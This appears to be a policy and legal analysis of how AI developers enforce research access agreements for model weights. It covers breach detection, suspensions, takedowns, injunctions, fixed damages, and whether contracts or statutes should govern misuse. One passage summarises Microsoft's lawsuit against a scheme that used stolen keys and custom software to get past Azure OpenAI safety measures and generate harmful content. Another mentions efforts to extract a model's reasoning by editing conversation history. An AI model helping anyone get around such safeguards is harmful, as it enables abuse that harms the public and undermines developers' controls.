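| Derivation test | Dated copies of both models | The recipient must submit a disputed model for testing |
| Public search | The page, the file and its hash, saved on the day of discovery | The recipient lists the accounts its team uses on hosting sites |
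| Audit | Logins, copies and jobs on every approved machine | Inspection without prior suspicion |
| Informant | The original message and any files attached to it | The recipient preserves devices and logs once it hears of a suspicion |

### Breaches that leave no trace outside

Private misuse on the recipient's own machines is the largest gap in detection. Suppose a university holds the weights and a researcher uses them to write phishing emails. The model sends nothing to the developer, and no copy appears in public for the developer to find and test for a fingerprint. An audit would find the weights on the approved machine in the approved room. Even a complete record of jobs might show only that someone ran the model for three hours, because job records usually leave out the prompts.

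The developer could require the university to log every prompt, but this would expose unpublished research and perhaps volunteers' personal data, and someone who controls the machine could switch the logging off. The university could instead keep the logs itself and open them only to an auditor investigating a specific suspicion. Under either arrangement, a researcher who had secretly copied the weights to a home computer would leave no record of using them there. A sale to a buyer who never publishes the model, or a small model distilled for private use, would be just as hard to detect.

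If a particular use would be too dangerous to go undetected, the developer should keep the weights and offer access through its own interface or a secure environment, where it can at least record the prompts.

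## Responding to a breach

Suppose the developer learns that the researcher in the earlier example left the 400 GB file in an open cloud folder and a stranger downloaded it. The developer has eight main responses, listed in the order it would normally start them.

| Response | What it needs | Speed | Recipient abroad | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access | Control of the account, environment or key | Minutes | Yes | Only on the developer's own service |
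| Preserve evidence | The developer's logs, and a duty on the recipient to keep its own | Hours | Yes, if it cooperates | Usually needs a court order |
| Demand deletion | A deletion clause | A day to ask, weeks to confirm | Yes, but the developer has to trust the answer | The developer can only ask, unless it has a trade secret claim |
| Send takedown notices | The address of each copy and a legal ground | Hours or days | Depends on the host | Yes, if the host cooperates |
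| Notify the institution | A named contact | The same day | Yes | Only if the stranger's employer is known |
| Ban the institution | A finding of breach, and something it still wants | After an investigation | Yes | Rarely matters |
| Seek an injunction | A good legal claim, and harm that money can't repair | Days or weeks for an emergency order | Only if a court can reach the recipient or a company it relies on | The same, without a contract claim |
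| Claim damages | Proof of breach, cause and amount | Often years | Through arbitration or a local court | Only under trade secret or similar law |

### The first two days

The developer can suspend access without anyone's consent, but this does little here because the universities hold an ordinary copy of the weights. Even if the developer closes their accounts on its other services, the leaked file will still run.

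The next two steps can conflict. If the developer tells the researcher to delete everything at once, she may erase the log that shows when the stranger downloaded the file and from which address. A letter to the officer who signed the agreement can put the steps in the right order and notify the university at the same time:

> We believe a copy of the weights has left the approved systems. Close the shared folder now, but do not alter its access log, the researcher's laptop or any login record. Tell us by 5 p.m. tomorrow who could open the folder. An independent expert will copy the evidence and keep it encrypted. When the expert confirms this is done, delete every unapproved copy and send us the deletion certificate.

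The agreement should already name the expert and require this cooperation, because a university under suspicion may want its lawyers to approve every step.

Takedown notices are quick, but the US procedure that Meta used against copies of LLaMA covers only copyright, which a developer may not hold in the weights. The sender must state under penalty of perjury that it acts for the owner of the right, and a knowingly false claim of infringement can make it liable for the host's and uploader's costs. If the uploader objects, the host generally restores the file within 14 business days unless the sender sues. A developer unsure of its copyright in the weights can base a copyright notice on any code or documentation in the same folder, and send a separate notice that the weights are stolen confidential information, citing the host's own rules. No US statute sets a takedown procedure for trade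 secrets, so the host may refuse the second notice, but hosts in the EU must provide a way to report any illegal content.

### Suspensions by the million

Developers use suspension far more than any other remedy. Henderson and Lemley (2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought money or an injunction to enforce its terms. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months.

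Bans on that scale include mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of them, or about 11%, up from about 3% in the previous half-year. These figures don't give an overall error rate, since users filed only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Still, they support the independent review of suspensions in the draft terms for the twelve researchers.

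A developer can also suspend access to enforce a term that a court might not uphold, such as a ban on competition. In January 2026 Anthropic cut off xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* links the decision to Anthropic's ban on building competing products with Claude. Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access in 2025.

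Suspension works less well against someone who can return under another name. Anthropic found that resellers of Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. It has since added a technical limit called preserved thinking, which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it first applied the limit to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because new accounts had the highest concentration of abuse. The limit covers every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

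### Two lawsuits since 2024

On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people in Virginia for using stolen customer keys and custom software to get into its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful content. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under laws on hacking, digital locks, trademarks and racketeering, and two Virginia torts, but not breach of contract. Someone who uses a stolen key has no permission to be on the system, so the anti-hacking statute fits this case much better than it fits a customer who breaks the rules.

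By 10 January 2025, 22 days after the complaint, a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website used in the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four developers of the tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the company also wanted to deter others. Collecting money from the developers would be much harder than seizing the website. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that the man in Hong Kong had a version of the software for Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so closing his access to one company's service would not have stopped him.

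A dispute over licensed legal data is closer to a dispute over an access agreement. Fastcase, a legal research company now owned by Clio, licensed its database to the Canadian company Alexi in 2021. The licence barred use "inconsistent with the Purpose" and any distribution of the data, as Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports. On 26 November 2025 Fastcase sued in Washington, D.C., alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a competing product. LawNext's *Fastcase files lawsuit against Alexi over alleged data misuse and trademark infringement* (2025) describes claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and trade secret misappropriation. Fastcase wants a permanent injunction, damages, Alexi's profits and the destruction of the trained model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*. Alexi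 denies any breach.

Alexi asked for its own emergency order because it had lost access to Fastcase's updated data and expected to lose customers. An update on Proskauer's *Licensing* page reports that the court refused on 18 December, calling the harm "too speculative" and not sufficiently corroborated. A researcher or partner who loses access to a model could be refused for the same reasons, so the contract should give it a right to a transition period. The case also shows how old wording can become unclear. The parties signed before most people had heard of generative AI, and a judge may now have to decide whether "internal research" includes training a commercial model.

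Developers themselves rarely sue. Henderson and Lemley suggest this is because many developers collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. A developer that sues to enforce its own terms might lose and strengthen the preemption doctrine, or win and help those websites sue it. Threats carry less risk, and Henderson and Lemley write that AI companies have threatened researchers whose results they disliked.

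### Getting an injunction

A developer seeking an injunction in the United States must generally show that it would suffer harm that money can't repair and that the order would be fair to both sides and the public. For an emergency order, it must also show that it will probably win. English courts ask whether there is a serious question to try, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Courts in both countries usually make the applicant promise or deposit money in case the order was a mistake.

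The developer has a good case for an emergency order if only one outsider has downloaded the weights, since the secret may still be recoverable. Once thousands of people have them, a judge may see little left to protect. The developer should bring the folder's access log, the fingerprint results and a witness who can explain them, because the court didn't accept Alexi's prediction without evidence. It also helps if the university agreed in the contract that a leak would cause irreparable harm, but that clause doesn't bind the judge.

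An American injunction against the university also binds its staff and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. The developer would have to identify and separately sue a stranger who found the file independently, because the injunction doesn't automatically cover that person. If the stranger is abroad, a court there may have to issue its own order.

Google's suit against two operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, shows that the later stages of a case can take months. SDNY Blog reports that a New York judge issued a temporary order on 7 December 2021 and that in February the clerk recorded the men's failure to respond. They then appeared, argued that nobody had properly served them and that the court had no power over them, and had the default cancelled. Google won a default judgment in November 2022, eleven months after the temporary order.

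### Why damages for a leak are hard to prove

A developer whose weights leak still has them, so it can't simply claim what they cost to train as damages. It has to prove how much worse off the leak made it. Suppose a university leaks the weights and the developer's monthly revenue falls from $40 million to $36 million, but a competitor launches a cheaper model that month. The university will argue that customers left for the competitor, that most people who download a 400 GB file were never going to buy anything, and that nobody could have expected a small research project to cause losses of $4 million a month.

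The developer may be unable to recover damages for some of the worst harm caused by a leak. If a criminal uses the leaked model to steal from pensioners, the pensioners suffer the loss, not the developer. A developer with no property right in the weights may also struggle to show that it was injured. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the court held that X couldn't show that copying public posts had injured it, because it didn't own them. A developer of secret weights has a stronger claim to injury, since the leak damages a secret it was keeping.

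The cost of investigating the leak is the easiest loss to prove. Trade secret law also lets US courts award the developer the recipient's profits, or a reasonable royalty for using the secret. English courts can sometimes award what the developer would reasonably have charged to release the recipient from its duty of confidence. This amount is easier to estimate if the developer has sold similar licences to commercial partners.

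### Fixing the sum in advance

A liquidated damages clause avoids this argument by setting the payment in the contract. US courts generally uphold the sum if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. They refuse to enforce a penalty, a sum so large that it punishes the breach instead of compensating for it. The law varies by state. In California, for example, a business that challenges such a clause must prove it was unreasonable when the parties signed.

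English law gives developers more freedom to set a fixed sum payable on breach. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v. Makdessi* together with *ParkingEye v. Beavis*, and held that such a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Barry Beavis had overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour. This cost the operator nothing directly, but the court upheld an £85 charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. The judges also said that courts should presume that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power know best what is reasonable in the contracts they negotiate.

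A single sum for every breach looks like a penalty, since a late form does far less harm than a public leak. The two universities could accept a scale:

1. **Late deletion certificate.** $500 a day, up to $20,000.
2. **A copy on an unapproved machine that no outsider obtained.** $50,000.
3. **A copy that an outsider obtained.** $1 million.

The developer should keep a record of how it calculated each figure. It might justify the $1 million with $250,000 for investigators, $150,000 for a year of searching hosting sites and sending notices, and $600,000 as the price it charges partners for a comparable copy. The clause should state that the payment replaces ordinary damages for the same loss but doesn't prevent the developer from suspending access or seeking an injunction.

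### Indemnities and foreign courts

A university may be able to accept a fixed sum but not an indemnity, because nobody knows at signing how large an indemnity will become. The US Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress hasn't approved, which rules out most open-ended indemnities. Many states limit public debt, which has a similar effect on their universities. British public bodies may need government approval for unusual liabilities. A private university usually has the legal power to sign an indemnity, but its insurance may not cover liability it took on only by contract.

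Public institutions also have trouble agreeing to outside courts. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that one state can't be sued in another state's courts without its consent, and a university's contracts office often has no authority to give that consent. States have immunity in federal court too. The Illinois forum suggested earlier would therefore suit a private university better than most public ones. A federal court can usually still order a state official to obey federal law, so the developer might get a trade secret injunction even where it can't get damages.

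A public university can agree, instead of giving an indemnity, to be responsible for its own staff as far as the law allows, up to a stated cap. The contract can leave open where each side may sue, or it can require each side to sue in the other's home courts. Arbitration is often more practical with a foreign university, because more than 170 countries have joined a convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. But an arbitrator has no power over anyone who hasn't agreed to the arbitration, and the parties should keep the right to ask a local court for an emergency order.

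### What a penalty deters

Suppose a recipient could make $200,000 by secretly selling a copy of the weights, and the contract sets a payment of $1 million for a leak. If the developer has a 10% chance of detecting the sale and then a 30% chance of collecting the money, the expected cost to the recipient is

0.10 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $30,000.

A recipient who cared only about money would sell. To make the expected cost equal to the gain, the payment would have to be

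$200,000 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) ≈ $6.7 million.

An American court would probably refuse to enforce that figure, because it is almost seven times the developer's own $1 million estimate of the loss. An English court accepts deterrence as a legitimate aim, but could still find the sum out of proportion. Better detection is the safer way to deter a breach. If fingerprints and audits raised the chance of detection to 50%, a payment of about $1.3 million would be enough.

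Losing future access can deter more because the developer doesn't have to win a case first. Suppose a university values its access to the developer's models at $500,000 a year and would lose it for five years. At 5% interest, that loss is worth about $2.2 million today. With the same 10% chance of detection, the expected cost is about $216,000, which is more than the gain. A ban also works across borders, as UK Biobank's exclusion of four Chinese hospitals shows.

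The calculation assumes that the person who gains from a breach also bears the loss. But a student who sells the weights just before graduating keeps the money, while her former colleagues lose access. The agreement should therefore let the developer ban named individuals wherever they work next. A ban also matters less to an institution that can switch to a similarly good open model or doubts that the developer would turn away an important customer.

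Some evidence suggests that losing access hurts even large companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It also reports that Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing. Both claims come from unnamed sources, and the threat to Moonshot's computing comes from a US export rule, not a contract.

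Governments can also punish companies that a developer can't reach, though the US had been slow to do so over distillation. 24matins' *L'IA chinoise accusée de franchir la ligne rouge américaine* (2026) reports that in July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, repeated that sanctions on Chinese AI companies were possible. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese AI company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation.

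### Which clauses a developer can enforce

The ratings below are for a negotiated, signed agreement over secret weights, mainly under US law. They would be lower for terms that a company posts for the public. A state university's immunity could also block claims for money.

| Clause | Legal strength | Visibility of a breach | Most usable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Strong if it names the project, weaker if it only says "research" | Good through an interface, poor on the recipient's machines | Suspend access or end the licence |
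| No onward transfer | Strong, because trade secret law supports the contract | Good if the copy becomes public, poor for a private sale | Emergency injunction, then fixed damages |
| No competing model | Weak, because of preemption and competition law | Moderate through an interface, poor for a held copy | Suspend access |
| No harmful use | Fairly strong if it names specific acts, weak if vague | Moderate through an interface, very poor for a held copy | Suspend or ban, and report any crime |
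| Publication review | Strong for a short review and listed removals, less certain for a veto | Very good, because the paper is public | Injunction before publication, though US courts are reluctant to block speech; a ban afterwards |
| Audit | Strong | Very good, because the developer knows when a recipient refuses | End the licence, or ask a court to order the inspection |
| Deletion | Strong | Good for a missing certificate, very poor for a hidden copy | Withhold new models, and charge the daily sum |
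| Fixed damages | Good if the sum matches a realistic estimate of the loss | Very good, because the developer knows when nobody pays | Court claim or arbitration |

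## Deciding where a contract is enough and where law is needed

A good agreement gives a developer some control over a university that signed it, but very little over a stranger with a leaked copy of the weights. It also gives the public no control over the developer. People who prefer contracts to regulation argue that contracts are quick to make, can be tailored to the particular risk, work across borders and are easy to revise as models change.

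### The case for contracts

Contracts are quicker to write than laws. Two universities and a developer can agree a research licence within months, whereas the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. But enforcing a contract in court can take years, and governments sometimes act quickly. The US order that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers in June 2026 took effect at once. The Commerce Department withdrew it 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

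Contracts can also be tailored to particular risks. A contract can set a limit of 100 MB a day for twelve researchers studying one 400 GB model, which no legislature would do. Henderson and Lemley add that private terms, if courts enforced them, could cover some harms that US lawmakers can't, such as hate speech or disinformation that the First Amendment may protect. But the developer chooses which risks to address, and it may care more about competitors than about the public. A badly chosen term can also do harm if many companies copy it. Henderson and Lemley give the example of blanket bans on medical diagnosis.

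A contract works across borders only when the recipient has something to lose. A Japanese university that signs a licence owes the same duties as one in Ohio, and Japanese courts will generally enforce an arbitrator's award against it. A company that conceals its identity with thousands of fake accounts can ignore the terms until the developer identifies it. Governments can also override a contract, as the June order did for Anthropic's customers in every country.

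A contract is usually easier to amend than a statute. Microsoft and OpenAI changed major terms of their agreement six months after announcing the previous version. However, the stronger party usually decides what changes, and a researcher may have to accept new terms or lose access. Legislators can get some of this flexibility by leaving details to a separate document. The EU did this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which can change without an amendment to the AI Act.

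### The case against relying on them

Critics of relying on contracts point out that a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Trade secret law also covers a stranger who knows that the weights are secret, but it no longer protects the weights once everyone has them.

The owner may also choose not to enforce the terms. Licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always forbid making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people do it anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so its case didn't depend on the licence terms.

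This objection is much weaker for access through an interface, where developers close millions of accounts. Even there, Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce bans on competing with them long before bans on harmful use, because competitors cost them money.

A third problem is that the people harmed by a breach are usually not parties to the contract. If a criminal uses a leaked model to defraud a pensioner, she can sue the criminal but normally has no claim under the research licence, and few universities would agree to a licence that gave her one.

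Developers can also waive terms under commercial pressure. Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its restrictions for the US Department of Defense. Governments also waive their rules. The Commerce Department issued export rules for model weights in January 2025 and never enforced them. But it announced that decision, so anyone could criticise it, whereas a company can exempt an important customer in a private email.

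The hardest objection to answer is that contracts can't restrain developers that release weights without asking anyone to sign one. A company that publishes a dangerous model under the MIT licence has broken no agreement, and even the most careful contract for the twelve researchers has no effect on that company.

### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley conclude that "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They worry that governments will count on protections that don't work. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether open models could make systems used in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice less fair. In response, Meta pointed to its policy prohibiting high-risk uses of Llama 2. That policy protects a patient or a defendant only if users obey it or Meta enforces it.

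People who favour private terms reply that the law moves too slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A rule is easier to test in a contract, because a developer can try it on twelve researchers for 18 months and drop it if it fails.

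Separating the rules about misuse from the rules about access resolves much of this disagreement. Fraud does the same damage whichever model the criminal used, so a general law should forbid it. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, which weakens the complaint about slow legislation. The parties to an access agreement, however, know far more than a legislator about which machines should hold a particular file and who should have a login.

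Contract terms are still useful against conduct that is harmful but legal, such as some disinformation. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts should perhaps enforce some narrow terms of this kind. But the terms only restrain users the developer can find, and it can seldom find someone running a downloaded model at home.

### What the law now requires

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most measures to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them. The table compares the main rules and pledges as of December 2026. None of them gives an ordinary university researcher a right to a copy of a model's weights.

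| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission, and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Follow detailed methods for meeting the Act's duties | Qualified outside evaluators, with "appropriate" access |
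| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society | Vetted researchers, but to platform data, not to weights |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | Nobody by right |
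| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above the same revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nobody by right |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Commission independent audits every year from 2028 | The auditors |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | An auditor each company hires |

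The EU rules go furthest on evaluation, but a contract still has to define the access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice, only that it may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They match these phrases to their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, but a regulator needn't accept that interpretation. A contract that promises only Code-compliant access is therefore too vague.

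Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test a released model and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on safety, privacy and disclosure. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show another way that it does.

The Digital Services Act has a better method for choosing researchers. A national regulator checks their independence, funding and data security, then orders the platform to share the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if sharing would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk, and the regulator decides. A similar law for AI models could stop a developer from turning away its critics. It would need to require that access take place in a secure environment, because neither the regulator nor the developer can retrieve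 a leaked copy of the weights.

Maximum fines vary widely by jurisdiction. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for the same company.

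### The White House pledges

The Accord has deadlines but no penalties. By 31 December 2026, each signatory should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the Accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it handed over no records until the summer.

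In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a large loophole in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and could profit from stricter rules. The contract between the audited company and its auditor will have to settle most of what the Accord leaves out, including the auditor's qualifications, which records the auditor may see, when the audit must be finished and who may read the report.

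Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Earlier pledges give some reason for caution about self-policing. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Klyman and colleagues found that companies had kept this promise unevenly, and that some still threatened researchers with bans or legal action. The Federal Trade Commission may act against a company whose public pledges mislead customers, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague pledge.

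Under a voluntary scheme created by an executive order of 2 June 2026, federal agencies can also test the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the scheme's framework was confidential and asked the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, a researcher or commercial partner can't tell whether a government test might delay the access a developer has promised, so the agreement should specify who bears the risk of any delay.

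### Export controls on weights

The United States no longer has an export category specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the change to 19 November and lists the category for weights, 4E091, among the provisions removed. The new controls concern advanced chips, and data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

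This doesn't mean weights can be sent anywhere. Sanctions and rules on military uses can still apply, and the department could issue another order like the one of 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why that order was legally doubtful. The order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally wasn't one. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

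On 26 June, four days before withdrawing the order, the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for one of the two models. An access agreement can prepare for a similar exemption. The twelve researchers could ask the developer to include this sentence: "If an export order interrupts access, the developer will include the universities in any request for an exemption, and the universities will supply the staff details it needs within two working days."

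### Laws that shape the contract

A legislature can let the parties write their own contract and still require certain terms, forbid others, or punish people who break the contract's terms.

**Prescribed terms.** California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put a hidden mark in the content their systems produce. As Henderson and Lemley describe, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

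Revoking a licence might achieve little if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. Here the statute itself requires the licensee to stop, and public lawyers can ask a court to enforce that duty even if the provider would rather keep its customer. But the provider's 96 hours to revoke the licence begin only when it knows about the change, so it can avoid having to revoke by never checking. A better law would also require periodic checks.

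California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. If the framework states that these weights never leave the developer's servers, the developer could face a penalty for sending a copy to the two universities, even if both obey the licence. The developer should check its framework, and update it if necessary, before signing the licence.

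**Licence review.** Another possibility, mentioned in the NTIA's 2024 report, is for an agency to review and approve a model's licence before the developer releases the weights. The NTIA didn't recommend this, preferring to monitor the risks. A reviewer might have noticed that Meta's 2023 LLaMA licence imposed no duty of confidence and required no security measures. But no licence can restrain someone who ignores it, so the review would be more useful if it also covered who will receive the weights and how they will store them.

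An American review scheme could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. When a government requires permission to speak, US courts generally insist on clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Requiring a decision within 30 days, with written reasons, would be a sensible start.

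Klyman and colleagues want policymakers to make a safe harbour for good-faith research a top priority, because companies have been slow to offer one. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is a possible model. It voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop customers from publishing honest reviews. A similar law for AI could read: "A term is void to the extent that it forbids or penalises good-faith safety research that follows reasonable disclosure rules." Unlike the 2016 law, it should also cover negotiated agreements, since outside evaluators usually sign those. Such a law would protect researchers who already have access, but developers could still refuse to grant access.

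**Criminal penalties for recipients.** A researcher who unlawfully discloses confidential personal information held by the UK's statistics authority can go to prison for up to two years. Parliament could create a similar offence for people who receive dangerous model weights under an agreement and knowingly pass them on. This would deter a student who plans to sell a copy just before graduating, because a prosecutor could charge her personally. The offence shouldn't cover honest mistakes, such as leaving the weights in an open cloud folder, or telling a public authority about a danger. Otherwise, careful researchers might refuse to work with the weights, and an evaluator might stay silent about a serious risk.

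### Which instrument can act on each risk

**A leak by a known partner.** The developer should rely mainly on the contract, because it knows who had the file and can suspend access, demand records and claim a fixed sum. Trade secret law and criminal law support the contract. The government may not hear about the leak, since SB 53 counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the agreement should require the developer to tell the relevant security agency immediately.

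**Misuse by a stranger.** If a stranger misuses the model through an account with the developer, the developer can close the account under its terms. If the stranger runs a downloaded copy, only public law is likely to reach them, through prosecutors, regulators or a lawsuit by the victim. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has published its weights. Chips are the obvious example, because a sanctioned company that can download the weights in an hour still needs hardware to run the model for millions of customers.

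**Suppressed findings.** A contract may itself be used to suppress findings, since a company can write in a veto and an evaluator that wants access may accept it. An evaluator with a strong reputation and its own funding can negotiate better terms, as METR did with Anthropic, but a new one probably can't. The law should therefore guarantee evaluators some rights that no contract can waive, including the right to say that a company removed a finding. SB 53 already bars developers from using contracts to stop employees responsible for safety from speaking up about catastrophic risks, but it doesn't protect an outside evaluator's staff, because they don't work for the developer.

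**Reckless release.** A developer that publishes its own dangerous model usually breaks no contract, so an access agreement can't prevent the release. The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but withdrawing published weights doesn't erase the copies people have already made, so a regulator has to act before release to be effective. SB 53 requires a developer to publish information about a new frontier model but doesn't let the state approve or block the model. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said after the June order that it wanted US law to let the government stop unsafe releases, under a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. Only legislation can give the government that power over developers that would never agree to it.
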